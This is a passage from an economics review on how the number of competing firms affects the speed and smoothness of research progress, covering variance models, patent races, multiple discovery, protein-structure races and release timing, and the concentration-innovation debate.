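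The best score barely changed overall, so the gain from another attempt roughly cancelled the loss of effort. On single-field problems, the loss was larger than the gain. On problems that combined several fields, the estimates suggest that an extra competitor raised the best score by 2.2 points. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the 2.2-point gain probably isn't. The published results imply a standard error of about 1.9 for that gain, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence that more competitors hurt results on routine, single-field problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help on uncertain problems that span several fields.

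The best scores also look oddly low. The paper gives their average as 314, only about 30 points above the 283 it gives for the average score in a room. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 300, so the best of 18 should normally be hundreds of points above the average. The summary figure may be a slip, but until someone explains the gap, the estimates for the best score deserve less trust than those for the average.

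The range of room sizes is also narrow, with 15 to 20 people per room in 99% of cases. If results are normally distributed, going from 15 attempts to 20 raises the average best by only 0.13 standard deviations, so the expected effect was small. An additional sample with smaller and larger rooms had a similar fall in the average score, but none of this shows what happens when a field grows from two competitors to five.

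TopCoder's rooms also show that the number of attempts and the number of direct rivals can vary separately. The company introduced the rooms partly because it feared that a single contest of several hundred people would put entrants off. A programmer in a room of 20 faced 19 rivals for first place, while hundreds of people across all the rooms tried to solve the same problem.

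## When many research efforts add up to smooth progress

A technology usually advances through a long series of discoveries, so the evenness of its progress depends on how the separate steps add up. Suppose a field's steps arrive at random at a total rate of L per year, and each moves the frontier forward by a random amount S. In a very short time dt, the chance of a step is L dt. Expected progress in that time is L E[S] dt, where E[S] is the average step size, and its variance is L E[S²] dt, where E[S²] is the average of the squared step size. If the steps are independent, both quantities add up over time. Progress over T years therefore has:

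mean = L T E[S]

variance = L T E[S²]

If all steps are the same size, the relative spread is 1/√(LT). Four steps a year give a yearly relative spread of 50%, and a hundred a year give 10%. Progress is less even when step sizes vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, for example, the figures rise to 71% and 14%.

The rate L is the sum of the firms' separate rates, as in the race for a single discovery. Ten firms that each make ten steps a year progress exactly as smoothly, taken together, as one firm that makes a hundred. The strict version of the conjecture therefore fails again, because dividing the same 100 researchers among more organisations leaves L unchanged. Raising total effort does make progress smoother. With four equal steps a year, each step equals three months of average progress, and with a hundred, each equals less than four days.

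Progress becomes smoother only relative to its average rate. As the average number of steps per year rises from 4 to 100, the standard deviation rises from 2 to 10, so someone who looked only at absolute changes would think the field had become more erratic.

### Reaching a distant goal

Now suppose a goal requires k equal steps in succession, and all firms can build on each step as soon as anyone makes it. The wait for each step has a mean and a standard deviation of 1/L. The total wait has a mean of k/L and a standard deviation of √k/L, so its relative spread is 1/√k.

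| Steps needed | One firm, 0.5 steps a year | Ten such firms | Relative spread of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ± 2 years | 0.2 ± 0.2 years | 100% |
| 25 | 50 ± 10 years | 5 ± 1 years | 20% |
| 100 | 200 ± 20 years | 20 ± 2 years | 10% |

The extra firms bring forward the date when the goal is reached, but they don't change the date's spread in proportion to the expected wait. That relative spread is smaller when the goal needs many small steps instead of a few large ones. More firms do make each year's progress smoother, because each year then contains more steps. Over any period in which the field makes 25 steps on average, its progress has a relative spread of 20%, whether the period lasts five years or fifty.

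### Repeated races in growth theory

Economists have built theories of economic growth around streams of this kind. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), Aghion and Howitt assume that each innovation multiplies productivity by a constant factor γ and makes the previous innovation obsolete. If innovations arrive at an average rate of L per year, yearly growth has mean L ln γ and variance L (ln γ)². This is the random-steps formula with progress measured proportionally.

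Innovations that each raise productivity by 5% and arrive every two and a half years produce average growth of about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Innovations of 0.5% that arrive four times a year produce the same average growth, but with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. In this model, a larger research workforce raises both the average and the variance of growth, and the number of firms employing those researchers has no separate effect.

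*Patentability, Industry Structure, and Innovation* (Hunt 2001) models an industry as an endless sequence of random patent races. A firm pays once to set up a laboratory, then competes in every race except those in which it already holds the current patent. The size of each improvement is random and doesn't depend on how much the firm spends. New firms enter until the expected profit no longer covers the cost of a laboratory. In this model, the number of firms is the main influence on the speed of progress, because each firm's research costs rise more and more steeply as it tries to go faster, while a new firm adds another laboratory.

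Progress therefore becomes smoother as more firms enter the industry in Hunt's model, because the total rate of steps rises while the distribution of step sizes stays the same.

Hunt also assumes that only improvements above a certain size qualify for a patent, while smaller ones become free to use. A stricter standard denies protection to more inventions but lets a patent holder earn profits for longer, since only a large advance can displace it. The number of firms, and with it the rate of innovation, is highest at an intermediate standard. Because only some improvements qualify, the frontier can advance much more steadily than leaders are replaced. If an industry makes 100 improvements a year and 4% of them qualify, the standard deviation is 10% of the average for the yearly number of improvements and 50% for the number of changes of leader.

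In *Innovations, Patent Races and Endogenous Growth* (Zeira, 2003), more research does much less for progress. Researchers in the model choose which innovation to look for, and some innovations are harder to find than others. One team is enough to find an innovation, but several may race for it. Because all innovations in a period are worth the same, researchers crowd into the easy ones until their chance of winning there is no better than elsewhere.

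Suppose the easiest innovation takes a team of 10 people, and the required team size doubles every five innovations. If the economy finds ten innovations in a period, Zeira's equations imply that it employs 400 researchers and that four teams race for the easiest innovation. An economy that finds twenty employs 3,200 researchers, and sixteen teams race for the easiest. An eightfold increase in research therefore only doubles the number of innovations. About 1,080 researchers could have found all twenty if only one team had worked on each.

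Growth in this model is perfectly smooth because each innovation is tiny and someone is certain to find it, so extra racers cannot make growth any smoother. Zeira also considers researchers who dislike risk. They prefer to work for one firm that employs every team in a race, because the winning team can then share its gains with the others. This concentrates research, which increases duplication and slows growth but does not cause jumps.

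The size of steps may depend on what researchers choose to do. Jovanovic and Rob (1990), in *Long Waves and Short Waves*, model the choice between looking for a major discovery and refining earlier ones. In their model, how often major discoveries occur and how far each is refined depend on researchers' beliefs and the relative cost of the two activities.

The balance between refinements and major discoveries affects smoothness because the variance formula squares the size of each step. Suppose a field averages 50 refinements a year, each worth 1 point, and one major discovery every two years, worth 100 points. Each activity contributes half of the average progress of 100 points a year, but the major discoveries account for 99% of the variance. The standard deviation of yearly progress is 71% of the average, compared with 10% if the field made the same average progress through 1-point refinements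 alone.

### When a few large firms dominate

The random-steps formula treats every step as independent, but teams inside a firm share managers, budgets and often an approach, so they may all have a bad year together. Suppose each firm's yearly output has a standard deviation of s times its average and varies independently of other firms' output. A firm with share wᵢ of the total then adds wᵢ²s² to the relative variance of total progress. Summing over firms and taking the square root gives a relative spread of s times the square root of the Herfindahl index, which is 0.58s for three equal firms and 0.10s for a hundred.

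Unequal sizes greatly weaken this averaging. If one firm does half of a field's research and 99 others divide the rest equally, the relative spread is 0.50s, the same as for four equal firms. If the second-largest of 100 firms is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on, the spread is 0.25s, about the same as for sixteen equal firms.

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) applied this reasoning to whole economies. It argued that shocks to individual firms can move national output, although economists had long assumed that they cancel out. If a million equal firms each had independent yearly shocks of 12%, national output would vary by only 0.012%. But the sizes of American firms follow a distribution close to Zipf's law, under which firms twice as large are half as common. The square root of the Herfindahl index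 for US sales was 5.3% in 2008, so shocks of 12% would make output vary by about 0.6% even before they spread from one firm to another. Despite having millions of firms, the economy would vary about as much as one with 360 equal firms.

Adding firms does little to smooth total growth when firm sizes follow Zipf's law, with a few very large firms and many small ones. If all firms are the same size, going from a thousand to a million cuts the variation in growth by a factor of about 32. Under Zipf's law, the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms, so the same increase only halves it. Gabaix found that shocks to the 100 largest US companies accounted for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. In Finland, a smaller economy, the phone maker Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of growth in 2000.

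Gabaix's result depends on large firms being as volatile, in percentage terms, as small ones. In his example, if Walmart doubled its number of supermarkets and each had independent luck, the variance of its growth rate would halve. Gabaix instead assumes that new supermarkets are subject to the same shocks as the old ones, so the variance stays the same. He reports that this is roughly true of firms' growth, but research could differ.

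The next table shows 100 equal research teams divided among different numbers of equal firms. Each team's output varies by a proportion s, and the outputs of different firms vary independently.

| Firms | Spread if all teams are independent | Spread if teams in a firm correlate at 0.5 | Spread if teams in a firm rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10s | 0.71s | 1.00s |
| 3 | 0.10s | 0.41s | 0.58s |
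| 10 | 0.10s | 0.23s | 0.32s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.10s | 0.10s |

One firm with a hundred independent teams makes progress as smoothly as a hundred firms. The conjecture holds in the other two columns, where total effort is the same in every row, but only because dividing the teams among more firms makes them more independent. A large firm could get some of this benefit without rivals by letting its teams choose their own methods and budgets.

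Separate firms may also have good and bad years together. If every pair of n equal firms has a correlation of ρ, the relative spread of their total is s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where s is the relative spread for a single firm. With a correlation of 0.5, going from three firms to a hundred cuts the spread from 0.82s to 0.71s, a reduction of 13%. If the firms were independent, the same increase would cut it by 83%. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of firms could bring the spread below 0.71s.

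Firms that pursue the same approach will have correlated results, and so will firms that depend on the same supplier. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that trouble in one sector can pass to its customers, then to their customers, and so on. Separate shocks to sectors produce large swings in total output only if some sectors are much more important as suppliers than others. By the same reasoning, if a hundred laboratories all buy a critical instrument from one company, irregular deliveries may make their combined progress uneven.

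### When a few inventions are worth most of the total

Averaging also works slowly when steps differ greatly in size. The evidence for this is mainly about the financial value of inventions. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) used eight data sets from companies and universities, in which the top tenth of inventions earned 48% to 93% of returns, the range given earlier. They conclude that even a very large portfolio of projects cannot remove most of the uncertainty about its total return.

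The random-steps formula gives the number of innovations a year needed to reduce the relative spread of yearly progress to 10%. The calculation assumes that step sizes follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, and sets the width of that curve to match a given share of the total for the top tenth of steps.

| Share of total value from the top tenth | Innovations needed per year |
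|---|---|
| 10% (all equal) | 100 |
| 48% | about 460 |
| 85% | about 20,000 |
| 93% | about 200,000 |

The third row uses the same payoffs as Scherer's simulated dartboard. A field that made 100 such innovations a year would have a yearly relative spread of 142%, whether the innovations came from three firms or a hundred.

Researchers disagree about whether the lognormal distribution correctly describes the very largest values. Evidence for it includes the university patent royalties, drug profits and returns on high-technology start-ups that Scherer examined in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation* (1996). In *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997), Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel asked owners to value German patents that had a 1977 application date and had been kept in force for the full term. The lognormal again fitted the high values best.

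Silverberg and Verspagen (2004), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look lognormal overall but find that the tails are heavier than a lognormal's. They estimate the tail exponent, which is lower when extreme values are more common, at about 0.7 for financial returns. A Pareto distribution has infinite variance if its exponent is 2 or less, and an infinite mean if it is 1 or less.

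If returns have an exponent of 0.7, adding more innovations never makes progress smooth. The most valuable innovation would account, on average, for a little under half of the total value, whether there were a thousand innovations or a million. With a lognormal distribution, enough innovations would average out. In practice, few fields produce 20,000 innovations a year, so the dispute over which distribution is right matters less than it might seem.

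The choice of measure matters more. Silverberg and Verspagen measured the importance of patents by how often later patents cite them and found exponents between 3 and 5. If all step sizes followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, a field would need only 133 steps a year to reach a relative spread of 10%, a third more than if the steps were equal. How uneven a field's progress looks therefore depends on whether one counts citations or profits, as well as on the choice of scale.

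Neither profits nor citations measure technical progress directly. Financial data may exaggerate how uneven technical advances are, because profits also depend on patents, marketing and market size, and a small technical lead can capture a whole market. Citations may understate the unevenness, because a patent that makes a whole field possible can receive only one citation from each later patent.

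### Secret and shared results

Research efforts add up only if firms can build on each other's results. Hunt assumes that rivals can figure out how any new invention works at no cost. Zeira assumes that patents last for one period, after which the knowledge is public. If firms keep everything secret instead, each has to make every step itself, and the frontier is only as far along as the most advanced firm.

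Suppose that each team makes four steps a year on average and that all steps are equal. After five years, the frontier has advanced as follows:

| Arrangement | Average number of steps | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 20 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Ten teams, all results secret | 27 | 2.9 | 11% |
| Ten teams, all results shared | 200 | 14.1 | 7% |

Secrecy mainly slows progress. Ten secretive teams get only about a third further than a single team would, although having ten chances to be lucky makes the frontier more predictable. If they share results, they get ten times as far as one team. Teams can share by publishing or by working within a single firm. If ten secretive firms merged, shared their results internally and kept up the same effort, progress would become faster and smoother, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

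The table assumes that isolated teams repeat the same steps, but historical evidence suggests that they often head in different directions. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews a study of the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of scientists' citations that went to work from the other side fell by 85% from its prewar level, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended.

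Mathematics was divided in a similar way during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After contact with the Soviet Union became easier, he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Diaconis and others in his position learned of decades of steady Soviet progress all at once. The timing of firms' published results can therefore make progress look more or less even than the research behind it.

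Sharing can also reduce duplication. When the US Patent Office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it had granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15%, according to Clancy. Most of the overlap continued, so a lack of published information was not its main cause.

### How often two teams find the same thing

If researchers often make the same discovery independently, much of their effort overlaps, and adding up their separate rates of discovery overstates the number of new steps. But the overlap also means that one team's failure will not delay a discovery for long.

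Long lists of multiples suggest that they are common. Ogburn and Thomas published a list of almost 150 in 1922. According to a passage by the writer Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton had found 261 by 1961 and remarked that scholars had independently discovered multiple discovery many times since the early 19th century. Merton also argued that nearly every discovery is a potential multiple. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, scientists worry so much about priority because they know that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. On this view, a discovery has only one discoverer when the first announcement comes before others have finished the same work.

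Clancy objects that a list of examples cannot show how common multiples are, because nobody knows how many discoveries it leaves out. Several studies have tried to supply the missing total:

| Field and period | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 | Chance that a rival publishes a project's result first | about 2.5% |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Proteins that two or more teams worked out independently | 2.9% |
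| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Lasting new technical terms that several papers introduced in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | Applications in formal disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the 1966 figure from a survey of 1,947 academics. Of these, 63% said that a rival had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened to their current project. Clancy doubles the 1.2% on the assumption that the average project was half finished. The figure for evolutionary medicine is probably too high, since one author may have used a new term in several papers. The protein study is the most convincing of the four, because nearly all structural biologists deposit their results in a common database before publication, so the database also records the work of those who lost the race.

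The patent figure looks far too low as a measure of overlap, because it includes only disputes that reached a formal decision. Thompson and Kuhn's much higher figure, 10 to 11%, came from a broader test that also counted partial overlaps. Clancy estimates that up to 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade, but warns that the true figure could be higher or lower.

Low rates of multiples support the view that research efforts add up. Suppose many ideas are within reach, all are equally easy to find, and teams find them independently. If 3% of the ideas found in a year have more than one finder, only about 6% of the available ideas have been found, and doubling the number of teams would nearly double the number of discoveries. If 84% had more than one finder, teams would already be finding 95% of the available ideas, and doubling the number of teams would produce only 5% more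 discoveries.

If a researcher drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2 to 3% a year, Clancy calculates a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. This counts against Merton's view that someone else would soon have made almost any discovery. However, ideas may become easier to find as the knowledge around them grows.

Clancy finds that independent discoveries of the same idea are much more common when researchers know the idea will be important. That fits Zeira's model, in which the innovations that offer the most for the effort attract the most teams. A new team working on minor steps is therefore likely to make discoveries that almost all add to the total, but one working on a recognised major problem may only bring forward a discovery that others were about to make. Where a few major steps account for most of a field's progress,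 extra teams will smooth that progress much less than the total number of discoveries would suggest.

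## How rivalry changes when results are released and how large they are

In the models so far, luck or the problem itself usually sets the size of an advance, and the advance becomes public once a firm has made it. Researchers often have some choice over both. A biologist with a promising result can publish it now or spend another six months improving it, but a rival may publish the same result in the meantime.

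### Choosing when to release

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two competing researchers. Each has a breakthrough at a random date that the other cannot observe, then decides how long to let the idea mature before publishing. Whoever publishes first gets priority. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) allows any number of firms. Each firm's breakthrough arrives at a constant hazard rate λ, after which the value of its innovation grows deterministically, quickly at first and then more slowly, until some firm files a patent and ends the race.

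In equilibrium, every firm files T months after its own breakthrough. A firm about to file knows only that no rival has filed yet, so no rival had a breakthrough more than T months ago. A given rival will file in the next instant only if its breakthrough came exactly T months ago, and the chance of that is λ per month. With N rivals, the risk that one of them files first is therefore Nλ per month.

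The firm keeps waiting while the improvement is worth more than the risk. If research has no running costs and the losers get nothing, Hopenhayn and Squintani's condition for filing becomes:

Q′(T) / Q(T) = Nλ + r

Here Q(T) is the quality of the innovation after T months, Q′(T) is its rate of improvement and r is the monthly discount rate. The left side is quality's percentage growth per month, which falls as the idea matures, so a higher risk on the right makes the firm stop sooner.

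For a worked case, measure quality as a share of the idea's full potential and let Q(T) = 1 − e^(−gT), so that the remaining gap shrinks at a rate g. Solving the condition gives:

T = (1/g) ln(1 + g/(Nλ + r))

Q = g / (g + Nλ + r)

The table uses g = 10% and r = 1% a month. In the first pair of columns, each firm has a hazard rate of 2% a month, so total effort grows with the number of firms. In the second pair, the firms divide a fixed total of 10% a month equally.

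| Firms | 2% each: delay (months) | 2% each: quality | 10% in total: delay (months) | 10% in total: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 91% | 24.0 | 91% |
| 2 | 14.7 | 77% | 9.8 | 63% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 53% | 7.5 | 53% |
| 10 | 4.2 | 34% | 6.9 | 50% |

Firms with more rivals release results earlier and in smaller amounts, even when the field's total research effort stays the same. This is because a firm worries only about breakthroughs by other firms. A single firm has no such worry, but when there are two equal firms, each faces a rival doing half of the field's research. Adding that first rival accounts for most of the change, and going from two firms to ten has a much smaller effect.

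In this model, the strict version of the conjecture holds for the size of a release but not for its timing. With a total hazard rate of 10% a month, the first breakthrough takes 10 ± 10 months, whoever makes it. Including the delay between breakthrough and release, the release comes after 34 ± 10 months with one firm and 17 ± 10 months with ten. If each release started a new race and firms treated every race separately, a lone firm would release half as often as ten competing firms, but its releases would be larger and more regularly spaced.

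Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that skill at finding ideas and skill at developing them have opposite effects on quality. In the formula above, a higher λ lowers quality because rivals become more dangerous, while a higher g raises it. When the two researchers differ in ability, the one who discovers ideas faster also lets them mature longer, because that researcher faces the slower rival.

Early release can be good for society. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that fear of a rival pushes firms to file too early for society's good. But each firm also ignores what its rivals spend while the race continues, which pushes it to file too late. They fitted an extended version of their model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, with four competing firms, and found that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took.

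Weakening patents in that model raised welfare by 5% if all four firms stayed, and by 46% if patents became so weak that only two could make a profit. Most of the 46% gain therefore came from having fewer rivals. The calculation is only an illustration, because Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how fast a seed's value grows with further research, so they chose a growth rate that matched the industry's research times and returns.

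### Evidence from protein structures

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this kind of haste in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A scientist typically grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and builds and refines a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Extra time spent on the crystals or the model can improve the result. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein to become public.

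In one model of a research race, two scientists first decide how much to invest in starting a project and then how long to spend on it. An important project attracts more investment, which makes a rival more likely and gives both scientists a reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that the most important projects will produce the lowest-quality work.

To test this, Hill and Stein had to separate the importance of a protein from the quality of the work on it. They measured importance, which they call potential, by predicting how highly a structure's paper would rank in citations over its first three years. They based the prediction only on facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains about 18% of the variation in actual citation ranks.

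The quality index combines measures of how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, and what share of the protein's building blocks sit at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

Hill and Stein compared protein structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a late-stage race, from a base of about 6%. Scientists took about 1.8 years to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure for a typical low-potential protein, and about two and a half months less for a high-potential one. The high-potential structures were also 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

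Important proteins might be harder to solve, which could also explain the quality gap. Controlling for molecule size reduces the gap by only about a tenth, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore examined structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about priority.

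Quality also falls with potential in the structural genomics groups, but less steeply. Hill and Stein subtract this pattern from that of other scientists and attribute the remaining quality gap of 0.4 standard deviations and time saving of over four months to competition. They consider the 0.4 figure conservative because the genomics groups may compete a little too.

A more direct comparison gives weaker support. Teams that ended up in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that actual races are a poor measure of that fear. When they instead use whether a protein is human to predict competition, they estimate that competition lowers quality. But the estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by seven standard deviations.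 That is a large effect even for such an extreme comparison, and human proteins may differ from others in ways the method misses.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in a survey of 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a rival was almost certainly working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who imagined they were almost certainly alone. The group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would make before submitting. Together with the direct comparison, the experiment provides stronger evidence that rivalry speeds up research than about how much it harms quality.

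In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, scientists in every field said they would work faster if they expected a rival. Structural biologists linked a project's importance to competition unusually strongly. Their field has a well-defined set of unsolved proteins, so they can easily agree on which ones matter. Where researchers disagree about what is important, they are less likely to crowd into the same projects and rush them.

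### The cost of doing the work twice

After a team releases a rushed protein structure, later teams often solve the same protein again. Their improvements close about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the first improvement takes 3.1 years on average to appear. Racing may therefore split one large advance into a smaller one and a later correction, which makes progress less uneven but delays the full result.

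The correction takes a lot of time because the second team usually has to start with new crystals. In Hill and Stein's hypothetical example, a scientist could produce a good structure in a year or a poor one in six months. If she produces the poor one, the next team still needs a whole year to produce the good one, so the two teams together spend a year and a half.

Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The lower figure is based on 18,963 repeated structures at $80,000 each, and the upper on 54,816 at $160,000 each. At their preferred cost of $120,000 per structure, the range is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

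The upper figures probably overstate the cost of racing, because they include every repeated structure, and only about 20,000 of these count as later improvements in quality. Even the lower figure depends on the assumption that nobody would have repeated any of those 20,000 structures without a race. But the estimates leave out the harm caused by waiting for better structures. Drug designers need fairly precise structures, and about 35% of the first ones from competitive labs were not detailed enough by one common standard.

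### What second place is worth

How much a scientist should hurry depends on what the loser gets. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) identified 1,611 races in the same archive. In each, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public, but the archive keeps deposits confidential until release. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers over five years. The loser therefore got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so these races are far from winner-take-all.

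A small penalty for losing should make scientists more patient. If losers keep 79% of the reward, they lose only 21% of it when a rival releases first, and the risk in the earlier formula falls from Nλ to 0.21Nλ. With ten firms at 2% a month each, this raises the quality at release from 34% to 68%.

However, scientists act on the penalty they expect. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected the loser of a race to receive 59% fewer citations, which would bring quality in the example back down to 46%. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, although the archive's records suggest it is about 3%. Scientists may therefore rush partly because they overestimate both the chance of losing and the penalty for it.

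Those fears have some basis. The citation penalty was close to zero when the loser's structure came out within a month of the winner's, but about 50% when it came out eight months later. The losing scientists' other papers over the next five years also received 20% fewer citations. Top journals rarely seem to accept a paper if a rival published the same finding before it was submitted.

Losing can also make a release larger. Some teams had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. They took 1.4 years longer to go from data to release than teams that lost after depositing, and they were more likely to put several structures in one paper. They could no longer be first, so they had less reason to hurry and more reason to offer something different. These figures cover only teams that carried on, so they don't show how many gave up.

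### Holding results back

A firm may also delay publishing a finished result because doing so would help its rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that must solve a first problem before they can work on a second. A firm that discloses its first solution collects a reward but lets its rival start on the second problem. If it keeps the solution secret, it can work on the second problem alone, but the rival may solve the first in the meantime and claim half the reward.

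In a simplified version of their model, the first solution is worth 10 and the second 30. Every firm has a hazard rate of 5% a month on whichever problem it is working on. There are no costs or discounting, and any rival that solves the first problem discloses at once. One firm has just solved the first problem:

| | Value of disclosing | Value of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 10 + 30/2 = 25 | ½ × 40 + ½ × (5 + 15) = 30 |
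| Nine rivals | 10 + 30/10 = 13 | 1/10 × 40 + 9/10 × (5 + 3) = 11.2 |

If the firm has one rival and keeps its first solution secret, it has an even chance of solving the second problem before the rival catches up. If it succeeds, it releases both solutions together, and the public sees a single jump worth 40. With nine rivals, one of them will probably catch up first, so the firm releases its first solution immediately.

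In general, if H is each rival's hazard rate on the first problem and μ is each firm's on the second, secrecy pays when:

μ × (value of second solution) > H × (value of first solution) × (N + 1)/2

Secrecy is therefore most attractive when the next advance is valuable and close, and when rivals are few or slow. With each extra rival, the second solution must be worth more to justify keeping the first one secret. In the example, secrecy is worthwhile only if there are fewer than five rivals.

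In Song and Zhao's full model, the firms also don't know whether the first problem has a solution. A firm that solves it early discloses the solution, but one that solves it later keeps quiet, because by then its rival has failed for so long that it may soon conclude the problem is insoluble and quit. A long period without releases can therefore end with two results released at once.

Doubt about a project's value can also cause delay. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies two players who each receive evidence about a risky project and compete to invest first. If the evidence is private, each player worries that the rival may be holding back because of bad news, so both wait for more evidence than they would if negative results were more likely to be public.

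How long firms expect to stay in a field can also affect when they release results. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model of repeated races, a firm that may soon leave gains little from letting others build on its results, so it keeps improving its current innovation instead of releasing it. Firms in the model release results later than is best for society when turnover is high relative to the number of competitors, and earlier than is best when it is low.

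### Public and private progress

When firms hold results back, the public record can jump even though the underlying work is steady. For example, if a laboratory makes one improvement of equal size every month but releases its work once a year, the public record shows no progress for a year and then twelve improvements at once.

Suppose ten such laboratories work in secret at the same pace, each making the same improvements and releasing them once a year, on evenly spaced dates. The public frontier then advances about every five weeks, by 1.2 improvements on average. Adding nine competitors makes public progress much smoother without making private progress any faster or steadier. But if one laboratory is at least a year ahead of the rest, the others' releases add nothing new, and the public frontier again advances in yearly jumps.

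An observer who saw only the releases might therefore think that research progresses more smoothly in fields with more competitors, when only the timing of announcements made it look that way. The Protein Data Bank makes it easier to tell the two apart because it usually records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the structure, and when the structure became public. For most technologies, including AI models that developers test internally before launch, outsiders may know only the release date.

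## What the data say about market concentration and innovation

Few studies of competition and innovation have records as detailed as the Protein Data Bank's. Most compare whole industries, using patents, research budgets or productivity to measure innovation, and their results conflict. Economic theory also offers good arguments on both sides.

### Schumpeter's argument and Arrow's reply

Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms in concentrated markets are well placed to innovate. They can pay for research out of their profits, and they keep more of what it earns. If rivals could copy a new product at once and push its price down to the cost of making it, nobody would recover the money spent on inventing it. Larger firms also gain more from inventions that cut costs. Saving £1 a unit is worth £1 million a year to a firm that makes a million units, but only £50,000 to one that makes 50,000.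 The smaller firm could license the invention to others, but as Gilbert points out, licensing usually depends on a patent or some other way to keep imitators out.

Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 by comparing a monopolist with a firm in a competitive industry, assuming that the inventor gets a perfect patent. The monopolist already earns a profit from the old technology, and an invention partly replaces that profit. Economists call this the replacement effect.

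For example, suppose that customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P, and that each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist charges 80 and earns 400. A new process that lowers the unit cost to 40 would let it earn 900, a gain of 500. A firm in a competitive industry earns nothing before the invention. With the new process it can charge just under 60, the lowest price its rivals can match, and earn about 800. The competitive firm therefore has more to gain from inventing the process, even though the monopolist would earn more with it.

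The comparison reverses if an outsider will make the invention whenever the monopolist does not. The monopolist then earns 900 if it gets the new process and nothing if the outsider does, so it would pay up to 900 for the invention, while the outsider would pay only 800. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) traces this argument to a 1982 paper by Gilbert and Newbery. A monopolist may therefore innovate slowly when no outsider threatens to invent first and quickly when one does, even though it is the only firm in the market in both cases.

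Gilbert's review finds modest evidence that large businesses profit more from new processes, which cut the cost of everything they make. There is little evidence that monopoly or high concentration helps businesses develop new products, and some evidence that such innovation thrives in more competitive markets.

Both arguments can be right within one economy. In the 1990s, Blundell, Griffith and Van Reenen studied British firms using a list of more than 4,000 important innovations identified by experts. As Griffith and Van Reenen recount, industries that became less concentrated or more open to imports later innovated more. Within an industry, however, firms with larger market shares innovated more, and each innovation added more to their stock market value.

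### Why the relationship might be an inverted U

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model in which competition first raises innovation and then lowers it. Each industry has two firms, whose technology is either level or one step apart. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can lead. If the leader innovated, the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and remain only one step behind, so the leader does no research.

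Fierce competition gives firms that are level with their rivals a strong reason to innovate, because they earn little while they are level and the one that gets ahead escapes the competition. It weakens a laggard's incentive, because catching up would earn it only the profit of a level firm, which fierce competition makes small.

Competition also affects how long industries spend with firms level or with one ahead. When competition is weak, level firms do less research and stay level for longer, so the incentive to escape competition matters more. When it is strong, one firm soon gets ahead and its discouraged rival takes a long time to catch up, so the laggard's incentives matter more. This shift in the mix of industries can bend the curve relating competition to innovation.

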